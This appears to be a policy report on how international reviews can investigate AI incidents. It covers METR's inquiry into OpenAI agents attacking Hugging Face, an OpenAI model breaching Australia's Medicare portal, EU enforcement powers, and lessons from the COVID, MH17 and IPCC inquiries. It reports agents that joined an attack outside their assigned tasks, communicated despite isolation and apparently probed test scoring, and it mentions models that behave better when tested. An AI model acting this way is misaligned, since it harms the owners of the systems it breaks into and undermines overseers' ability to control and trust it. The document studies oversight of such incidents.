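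The outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After the outside researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

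With this access, they established that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored rather than steal the answers. No outsider could have worked this out from Hugging Face's records alone, because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

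The researchers had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, one of which the company had added. Other subjects were out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The researchers also could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could no longer use it.

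Another weakness was that there was so much text that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They caught it making mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Reviewers with more time could check more by hand, but they would need a different model to remove the conflict of interest.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR said the text disclosed every removal that was important to its conclusions. But it also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. The researchers stood by their conclusions, but this is a serious drawback of voluntary access, because investigators who need the next company's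 invitation have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

METR has said a thorough investigation would need more than it received here. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the American agency that investigates air crashes, required by law if companies would not agree. The external auditors promised in the White House Accord could become another source of evidence, but only if the companies let them share their findings.

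### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the company's head, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. A separate Senate inquiry had asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to attend, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). An Australian committee cannot in practice compel a witness who stays in California, so this one depended on OpenAI's wish to repair its reputation.

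Kwon agreed at the Australian inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Victims may have the records of an incident, but they first need to know that it happened, which limits what a review can learn from them. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

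The committee could not find out how many other breaches there were, because OpenAI did not know either. OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. During their whole investigation, METR's researchers used model access worth less than OpenAI was spending each day. Even if OpenAI gave an international review all of its data, the reviewers could afford to search only a small part of it.

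Other answers rested only on the companies' word. OpenAI said its model had accessed no personal health records. Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both statements may be true. Australian officials can check OpenAI's claim against their own server logs, but nobody outside Anthropic can check what it said about the transcripts.

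The Australian government also ordered a rapid review of the incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* required officials to judge whether Australia's laws and arrangements for sharing information were good enough, and what AI companies should have to report. The review should help Australia respond faster next time, but it did not cover why the model had behaved as it did.

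### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer even if it finds no other offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

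The Commission sent its first requests in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright ones. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Virkkunen's figures roughly match the total of more than 30 that the Commission announced on 1 September, reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

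These requests are more powerful than anything the Australians or METR could do, because the companies have to reply. If the written answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. So far the public knows roughly what the Commission asked and the names of a few of the companies, but not their answers. The requests are a preliminary step, and the Commission has to protect the trade secrets it receives. An international review has no right to see the replies, but it could ask for a summary, such as how many of the ten companies had paid for an outside evaluation, without learning any company's secrets.

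The legal powers may also be weakest over the kind of models involved in the recent incidents. The Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, but the models behind the Medicare breach and most of the Hugging Face attack were unreleased. It is unclear how much the Commission could demand about a model that a company never sells. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did brief the Commission on their hacking incidents before its powers took effect (Foo, 2026). The approaching deadline may have encouraged them, but they gave the information without a formal demand.

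Whistleblowers could reveal what companies leave out of their answers, especially about training and internal models. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a confidential channel where people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the Act and answer follow-up questions, according to Anadolu Agency's *EU launches 'whistleblower tool' for AI to ensure safety, transparency* (2025). The reports go to the AI Office rather than to any international review. Scientists would also struggle to cite an anonymous claim they could not confirm elsewhere, so such claims may be most useful for helping investigators decide which documents to request.

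### Would American companies resist their government?

The US government intervened at least three times in 2026 over who could use Anthropic's models. In April it opposed the company's plan to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos. Officials worried about security, and some also feared Anthropic would not have enough computing power left for the government's own use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

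On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic shut down both models for all customers that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards. AISI had already tested both models by then, but the order's wording would have stopped British testers from continuing.

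In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic appears to have complied. It had good reason to treat the request almost like an order, because three months earlier the same government had shut down two of its products within hours.

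In October, Narayan announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He warned that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles for the renewed access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The British seem to have regained access through diplomacy, not because the companies insisted on it, and few sponsors of an international review could do the same.

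Pressure has not had the same visible effect on information about incidents. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney and told more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, and nothing publicly known suggests that the White House tried to stop it. A government worried about dangerous hacking tools has more reason to withhold a new model than to withhold a report of what an old one did. Reviewers are therefore more likely to get incident reports than early access to models. But Washington has not directly ordered OpenAI to withhold such reports, and the company might comply if it did.

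European fines might not help in that case. Suppose the Commission demanded access to a model that an American export order had closed to foreigners. If the company obeyed the Commission, its staff could face criminal charges at home. The company would probably rather pay the fine or withdraw the model from Europe.

### Would Chinese developers?

Formally, the Commission has the same powers over Chinese developers that offer models in Europe. Several of them received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). But a company with few European customers has less to lose by ignoring a request, and Chinese law gives it a reason to do so. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies need official approval before they hand data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities. Chinese officials could argue that this covers the Commission's requests. In that case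 they would not need a special order like the one the Americans issued in June.

It is also unclear whether a Chinese laboratory would admit outside investigators after an incident, as OpenAI did. Lee and Hedlin describe private Chinese institutes that cannot demand internal logs, which suggests that foreigners would have even less chance of access.

Models with published weights are the main exception to a review's need for the absent state's help. The Chinese government cannot take back a model that people abroad have already downloaded, so reviewers can keep testing it regardless of China's relations with other countries. But Lee and Hedlin note in Delo that a developer knows much less about how people use, alter and misuse a model once its weights are public. Reviewers would then have to find evidence of misuse scattered among users and victims in many countries, though no single government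 could block all of it.

If Chinese developers began withholding the weights of their strongest models, as the scheme from Z.ai and Concordia AI would allow, reviewers would lose their best source of information on Chinese AI. They would then depend on voluntary access in China too, where companies have less experience of granting it and the government could more easily forbid it.

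## How did earlier inquiries fare when a powerful state stayed out or limited access?

Disease experts, air-crash investigators and climate scientists have all had to work without a powerful state's full cooperation. China held most of the evidence about the first COVID-19 infections and decided how much of it foreign experts could see. Russia denied any part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 and used its permanent seat on the Security Council to veto an international tribunal. The United States withdrew from the IPCC while scientists were preparing the panel's next set of reports. The MH17 investigators still reached the firmest conclusions of the three groups.

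### The origins of COVID-19

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, commissioned the study in May 2020. According to WHO, the resolution asked its director-general to work with countries to identify the virus's "zoonotic source", meaning its source in animals, and how it had reached humans. This wording presupposed an animal origin. China supported the resolution. Australia had called for an independent inquiry a month earlier, and in May China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. Chinese officials said the tariffs were unrelated to Australia's call, but other governments may have become more cautious about demanding an inquiry.

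WHO cannot send investigators into a country without its government's permission, so WHO had to agree terms with China. The text (WHO, 2020) is dated 31 July, but WHO did not publish the details until 5 November, according to National Geographic. Chinese scientists would carry out the early studies, and foreign experts would then join them in China. The Peninsula reported that the foreign experts were to plan longer-term research that built on China's findings, so they would start from data they had not collected.

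*U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins* (Nebehay, 2020) reported the US objection that WHO had not negotiated the inquiry's terms transparently and that the terms departed from the mandate member states had agreed. The complaint about secrecy was fair, but the US had given notice in July 2020 that it was leaving WHO, which can't have increased its influence over the terms.

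The team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members and worked in Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The foreign members spent the first two weeks in quarantine. Peter Daszak, the only one based in the United States, ran an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory most often suspected of a leak. Critics reasonably questioned whether he could judge that suspicion impartially.

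China admitted the team but restricted what it could examine. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team asked for raw data on 174 people who fell ill in December 2019 but received only a summary. Chinese scientists had also searched about 76,000 medical records from October and November 2019, found 92 patients whose symptoms might have been COVID-19, and ruled out all of them. The foreign experts could not repeat the search. They spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where they could question staff but not audit the laboratory.

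In March, WHO (2021) released the joint report, which ranked four ways the virus could have reached humans. The team judged it "likely to very likely" that the virus had passed through an intermediate animal and "extremely unlikely" that it had come from a laboratory accident. It could not identify the animal or the first human infection.

The head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, immediately said that the team had had trouble getting raw data and had not examined the laboratory hypothesis extensively enough. The United States, Britain, Japan and 11 other governments also complained about the delay and the lack of original data and samples. In May, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that the team had not given the two main explanations balanced consideration.

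Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international members, told Danish television in August 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory in the report. They eventually accepted one on condition that the team did not recommend specific studies of the idea. So the phrase "extremely unlikely" was partly negotiated, and readers in March could not have known this.

In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that included auditing laboratories in the area where the first cases appeared. China rejected it within a week. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, said the plan showed arrogance towards science, and Chinese officials argued that the search should move to other countries. China could stop the work on its own because the terms gave WHO no right to continue without it.

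Scientists abroad still made some progress. One group used maps in the joint report to work out where 155 of the December patients had lived, and found that the addresses clustered around the Huanan market, where traders had sold live animals. In early 2023 Chinese researchers uploaded genetic sequences from market swabs to an international database. A French scientist noticed them and, with colleagues, downloaded them before they disappeared from public view. Some swabs that had tested positive for the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This placed susceptible animals at the market but did not prove that any of them was infected.

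WHO had meanwhile created a permanent expert group, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), under its *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021). WHO appointed 27 international experts that November, and they met in closed sessions for three and a half years, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. China did not hold half the seats in this group and had no say over its text.

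SAGO published its report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), on 27 June 2025. The experts found that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but they could not rule out a laboratory accident. They had not received much of the information they needed to evaluate every hypothesis fully (WHO, 2025). Tedros appealed again to China "and any other country" with relevant information to share it. His wording also covered Western governments, whose intelligence agencies had formed views on the laboratory hypothesis without publishing most of their evidence.

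The group was not unanimous. Global News reported that one member resigned and three others asked WHO to remove their names. In *Nature*, 23 of the original 27 members stood by the conclusion in *COVID's origins*, and repeated that nobody could be certain when, where and how the virus entered the human population until more data became available.

SAGO's leading hypothesis was much the same as the joint team's, but SAGO was less dismissive of a laboratory accident. China no longer had to agree to the wording, so the experts could say that an accident remained possible, partly because Chinese data was missing. Their independence did not get them that data. No government or court has been able to act on either report, and WHO still has no power to inspect a laboratory against a state's wishes.

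### Flight MH17

Flight MH17, from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, crashed in eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. Aviation rules gave Ukraine the right to investigate because the crash was on its territory, but Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists there and was itself a possible suspect. It delegated the technical inquiry to the Dutch Safety Board, an independent agency tasked with explaining the crash without assigning blame. Prosecutors and police from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a joint investigation team to identify the people responsible.

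Russia at first voted for a Security Council resolution that called for an independent international investigation and demanded access to the site. But Russian officials denied that Russia was involved and put forward several other explanations, including a Ukrainian fighter jet and a Ukrainian missile. In July 2015 Malaysia, on behalf of the five countries in the joint team, asked the Security Council to create an international tribunal. Eleven members voted in favour and China, Angola and Venezuela abstained, but Russia vetoed the proposal, calling it premature and politicised.

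The separatists controlled the crash site, and the Dutch could not start removing the wreckage until November 2014. Investigators still had plenty of evidence. The separatists had handed the flight recorders to Malaysian officials, and British specialists read them. The cockpit microphones had picked up a very short, loud noise at the end of the recording. Investigators also found metal fragments, some shaped like bow ties, in the bodies of the crew.

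The Safety Board reported in October 2015 that a 9N314M warhead, carried by a Russian-made Buk missile, had exploded just outside the cockpit. It narrowed the launch site to an area of 320 square kilometres. Russian representatives took part in this inquiry, received a draft and objected to it. The board published its replies to their comments and kept its conclusion. Russia could have influenced the text with good evidence, but it could not make publication conditional on changes.

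The criminal investigators had the much harder task of finding out who fired the missile. Ukrainian intelligence supplied intercepted phone calls. The team interviewed more than 200 witnesses and collected local people's photographs and videos of a Buk launcher on the road. Bellingcat, a volunteer group that investigates using public material, compared dents and markings on the launcher with pictures of a Russian military convoy posted online weeks earlier. In 2018 the joint team concluded that the launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd anti-aircraft brigade, based in Kursk.

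Even friendly states withheld some evidence. The United States said it had satellite data on the launch, but it gave Dutch prosecutors a written summary and kept the images secret. Ukraine's part in the team was another weakness, because Ukraine supplied many of the calls and had an obvious interest in the result. The investigators therefore checked the calls against mobile-phone mast data, photographs and witness statements. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder in their absence and acquitted a third Russian. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and none of the three convicted men has served any time for the crime.

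The team suspended its investigation in February 2023 because the evidence it still needed was in Russia, where witnesses feared to speak. The prosecutors reported "strong indications" that President Putin had approved the supply of the missile system to the separatists, but they did not have enough proof to bring a case, and as a head of state he had immunity anyway. They also could not identify the crew who fired the missile or establish why they fired it.

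After the veto, the Netherlands and Australia looked for institutions where Russia could not block a decision. In 2022 they took their case to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. Russia walked out two years later, but in May 2025 ICAO's governing council ruled that Russia had broken international air law. ICAO (2025) called this the first time the council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. A "large majority" of the council supported the ruling, according to a Dutch government statement in *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17* (Kyiv Independent).

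The European Court of Human Rights followed on 9 July 2025 with a unanimous ruling against Russia, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group (2025). The court had combined the Dutch case with several brought by Ukraine, according to OSW's *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). Russia had left the European human rights convention in September 2022, but the judges could still rule on what it had done before then. They held it responsible for the deaths and for the additional suffering its denials and obstruction had caused the families, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025).

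Neither ruling has yet produced compensation. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) records that the two governments asked the ICAO council to order Russia into negotiations, with a timetable. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice instead. Its spokesman said Moscow considered the human rights judgment void, according to *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*.

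The Safety Board's work had a more practical effect, which did not depend on Russian consent. The board found that Ukraine had had enough reason to close its airspace, and it urged states and airlines to assess the danger of flying over wars more carefully. Many airlines did so, but the change was incomplete. In January 2020 Iran left its airspace open during a confrontation with the United States, and its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran.

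### The IPCC without the United States

Governments created the IPCC in 1988 and jointly commission its reports. The United States began staying out in February 2025, when the Trump administration kept US officials and scientists from a planning meeting in Hangzhou, China. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* described this as the first American absence in the panel's history. Katherine Calvin, the elected co-chair of the group that assesses ways of cutting emissions, was among the scientists who stayed home. The administration also ended support for that group's technical staff. An official predicted in Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* that losing them would delay the group's work.

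The United States formally withdrew from the IPCC in January 2026, when it also left more than 60 other organisations. The IPCC replied that participation was voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". A later US administration could therefore return simply by sending a delegation.

American scientists remained involved in the IPCC when their government left. The IPCC lets observer organisations nominate authors, and when the government failed to put names forward in 2025, the American Geophysical Union and a group of universities nominated American scientists instead. The IPCC selected its 664 authors that August. Some Americans have still lost federal jobs or travel money, and the IPCC does not pay its authors, so a scientist needs an employer willing to support the work as well as a nomination.

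Money has been a greater difficulty for the IPCC, but the sums are small. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the panel's annual operating budget at about $9 million, all from voluntary contributions. Its trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because the United States stopped paying. In March 2026 the panel was spending more than it received, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A few rich countries could easily replace the American share. By comparison, OpenAI was spending more than the IPCC's annual budget every 18 days on searching its own logs after the Medicare breach.

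Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) described the budget shortfall as one effect of the US withdrawal and suggested that European countries and China could take larger roles. That would keep the panel going but might change which governments have the most influence over it.

The panel's worst problem began while the United States still took part. Governments have failed at six meetings in a row to decide when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. The first two failures were in 2024, in Istanbul and Sofia. Governments disagree about whether all three reports should appear before the second "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028.

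The states that have held up the schedule for the IPCC's seventh assessment (AR7) attend its meetings. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus want two of the reports in 2029, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026). They say that a tighter schedule would overburden experts and leave out research from poorer countries. The Least Developed Countries group called the delay a "betrayal". At the October 2025 meeting in Lima, Antigua and Barbuda's delegates pointed out that the timetable had usually been a procedural matter, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

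At the sixth attempt to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's next reports, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four, which are listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Two would finish all three reports by September or October 2028, one would delay the report on cutting emissions until February 2029, and one would leave two reports until the middle of that year. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session without a decision. Countries had not agreed on a budget either, and the panel was left in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The crisis therefore resulted from both the loss of American money and a quarrel among the remaining members that stopped them from approving a budget.

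Nearly 120 of the authors then signed an open letter promising to keep working, as UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock* reported. Two of the three groups were preparing their first drafts for review, and the third was finishing its first draft. The scientists could keep writing without an agreed schedule, but they needed money to hold approval meetings.

Governments met again online in early December and approved a budget for 2027, which removed the risk that work would stop at the end of the month. They put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Skea as saying he was encouraged. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical climate science, called the IPCC's announcement of the deal "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue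 only under very difficult conditions.

The American withdrawal has not yet prevented the authors from reaching any particular conclusion, because they assess published research and can still use American papers. American officials have given up their chance to object when governments approve the summaries line by line. The Trump administration has also closed climate research programmes and cut their funding, which may do damage later by leaving future authors with fewer American measurements to assess, whether or not American diplomats return.

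### Three differences between the cases

Three cases are too few to show how often a review succeeds without a powerful state, and these were chosen because they are well documented and turned out differently. Reviews that a powerful state prevented from starting left no report to study, and the IPCC has not finished its assessment. Comparing the cases can still suggest why some reviewers learned more than others.

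The COVID-19 study needs two rows in the table, because the joint team and SAGO worked under different conditions.

| Review | Where was the evidence? | Did the conclusion need the state's consent? | Could anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint WHO-China study, 2021 | Mostly in China | Yes | Only with China's agreement |
| SAGO report, 2025 | Mostly in China | No | Only with China's agreement |
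| MH17 investigations | Mostly outside Russia, except on the chain of command | No | Yes, but nobody could enforce the rulings in Russia |
| IPCC after the US withdrawal | In published research worldwide | No, because the United States was absent | Yes, each government could cut its own country's emissions |

How much the reviewers could find out seems to have depended mostly on where the evidence was. The Dutch had wreckage, recordings and thousands of photographs, and could identify the weapon and the brigade it came from. When they needed evidence from inside Russia, they did hardly better than the experts on COVID-19 had done with China. SAGO had years to work and was free to write what it believed, yet it could not settle the question of COVID-19's origin.

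Needing the state's consent affected how honestly reviewers could describe their uncertainty. The joint team worked with Chinese officials' approval and dismissed the laboratory hypothesis, which it had barely been able to test. SAGO had little more evidence about the laboratories but said accurately how little it knew. Readers could learn more about what happened in Wuhan from that admission than from the joint team's confident ranking of the hypotheses.

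Whether anyone could act on a finding depended on arrangements that existed before the dispute. Russia had signed the aviation and human rights treaties years before the crash, and neither treaty let it veto a ruling. China had accepted no comparable duty to let outsiders inspect its laboratories. By contrast, a government that accepts a climate report can cut its own country's emissions without waiting for others, whereas the Baruch Plan for atomic weapons could not work unless the Soviet Union joined.

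### What carries over to AI

An AI incident can resemble the MH17 case if the damage is abroad. If an American company's AI agent breaks into an Australian server, Australian officials have the server's logs, much as the Dutch had the wreckage. From the logs, they can establish what the agent opened and when. The company's transcripts are like the evidence inside Russia, which outsiders could not reach without Russia's help.

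The comparison is weaker on identifying the cause. Experts recognised the warhead from its fragments, but investigators may not be able to tell from a server log which model was behind an intrusion, or even whether it was an AI model. Russia could not have hidden the loss of an airliner, but without OpenAI's email, Australia might not have known there was a Medicare breach to investigate.

In Wuhan, Chinese officials controlled the hospital records, the laboratories and the visitors' schedule. Reviewers of American AI have an advantage because the evidence belongs to private companies, which may want to share it even if their government would prefer they didn't. A review of Chinese AI companies could face conditions similar to those in Wuhan, though published model weights, like the genetic sequences that foreign scientists downloaded in 2023, are hard to withdraw.

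Officials closed and disinfected the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, a year before the foreign experts arrived, and later testing could not recover what the cleaners had removed. Evidence about AI also disappears quickly. OpenAI deactivated the main model from the Hugging Face attack before outside researchers could run it. Sponsors of an AI inquiry should therefore ask on the first day for a copy of the model and its logs, even if they need months to agree on who may examine them. The company could keep the copy sealed in the meantime, so the request would require little effort and reveal nothing.

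The terms of the Wuhan visit suggest that a company or government that gives reviewers access to an AI laboratory may want a say over the wording of their report in return. Reviewers could accept a joint visit to collect facts and leave the conclusions to people whom the host did not choose. They should also publish the terms before the visit and list every request that the host refused. If WHO had done this in 2021, readers could have judged how much weight to give the finding that a laboratory leak was "extremely unlikely".

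The UN's AI panel shares only some of the climate panel's problems. It too could lose money if the United States stopped paying its UN dues. But no government has to approve its report, and the General Assembly can settle its future by a vote, so a few governments could not hold up its timetable for nearly three years, as they have at the IPCC. If sponsors adopted a consensus rule in the hope of attracting the United States, they would give every other participant the power to cause such delays too.

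The time available is a more serious difference. The Safety Board took 15 months to explain the crash, SAGO took more than three years, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled on MH17 almost 11 years after the crash. Aircraft and missiles change slowly enough for such findings to stay useful, but AI models change faster, so reviewers would need to publish early findings and correct them later. A ruling on who was responsible would stay useful for longer.

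At present, though, no treaty has a tribunal clearly entitled to decide whether a state is responsible when a company's AI agent breaks into computers abroad. The Dutch and Australian governments could get around Russia's veto because their predecessors had negotiated the treaties long before anyone knew which state would be accused. Governments that want an AI inquiry to have legal consequences would have to agree on the rules, and on who judges, before an accident happens.

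## What have AI reviews achieved with the United States outside?

A review has an output when its authors publish a report. It has reach if officials, companies or researchers use the report, and an effect if any of them then act differently. For example, reviewers might report that some models recognise a test and behave better during it. The review has reach if staff at a testing institute quote this finding in a briefing for ministers, and an effect if they also redesign their tests because of it.

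Effects are much harder to prove than output or reach. The institute's staff may have read the original studies long before the review came out, or may themselves have caught a model cheating. Officials also like to cite reports in support of decisions they have already made.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before an AI summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed, and the advisers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Scientists from both the United States and China therefore worked on it, but China's government backed it, along with Britain, the EU and others, while the US government did not.

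The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI had improved quickly but unevenly. In 2025 the leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that would take a programmer half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used AI.

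On misuse, the writers reported that an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI, but it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. The writers had seen no effect on overall employment, but they did see signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some jobs exposed to AI, such as writing.

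They also judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Five months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This did not strictly contradict the judgement, because OpenAI was able to shut the agents down, but it would have badly surprised an official who had read only that sentence. They had also warned about models that exploited loopholes in evaluations, which would have made the break-in less surprising to an official who read further.

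The United States declined to be named as a backer of the report. According to Bengio, American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The administration does not seem to have explained publicly whether it disliked the content or did not want to be part of an international report. The refusal changed very little in the text, because no government had the power to approve or block it. If Bengio's account is right, American officials still had some influence on the report through their comments.

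The 2025 edition, the first, named the US Commerce Department among its participants. It came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump took office, so the American support came from the Biden administration. Less than two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The earlier American backing evidently did not commit the new administration to taking the report's findings seriously.

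### The UN panel's *Preliminary Report*

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its findings on 1 July 2026 in seven areas:

- AI science, recent advances and where they may lead
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
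- management, governance and reliability

The panel's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also argues that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio, for example, said in a statement carried by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.

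The claim about late evidence is plausible, but a government can't decide what to do from it alone. If waiting for proof is dangerous, almost any precaution sounds reasonable, even a very burdensome one that would prevent nothing. The panel would also need to say how much evidence each kind of measure requires. A government might reasonably require incident reports on weak evidence, because they impose little burden and are easy to abandon, but want much stronger evidence before it halted training.

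Late evidence is also a problem for the panel itself, because it relies on published research. If scientists tested a model in January 2026 and published the results that summer, the results would be 16 months old when the panel cited them in its next annual report in May 2027. At the rate of progress the panel reported, the software tasks that AI can complete would by then be about 5 to 16 times as long as at the time of the test. The panel's short briefs reduce this delay, and the first came out about two months after the Hugging Face attack.

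Other findings will stay useful for longer. The panel documented links between severe harm to mental health and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. According to Tanner and colleagues, it also argued that poorer countries suffer both from poor access to AI and from having little influence over how companies develop it. This gives developing countries a scientific basis for asking for more than cheap subscriptions to foreign models.

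Critics have found the panel's independence its weakest point. Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses, in an article headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Such ties do not prove that anyone softened a finding, and in July the panel was quite blunt about how far safety depends on developers' goodwill. But they give a government that wants to ignore the panel an easy excuse, which the UN could have weakened by publishing the members' declarations of interest from the beginning.

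### The first Global Dialogue

The panel presented its report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, which had sessions on AI's opportunities, the AI divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and a target for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

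The United States had skipped the Dialogue's launch but sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak at this session, so it took part without endorsing the process. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

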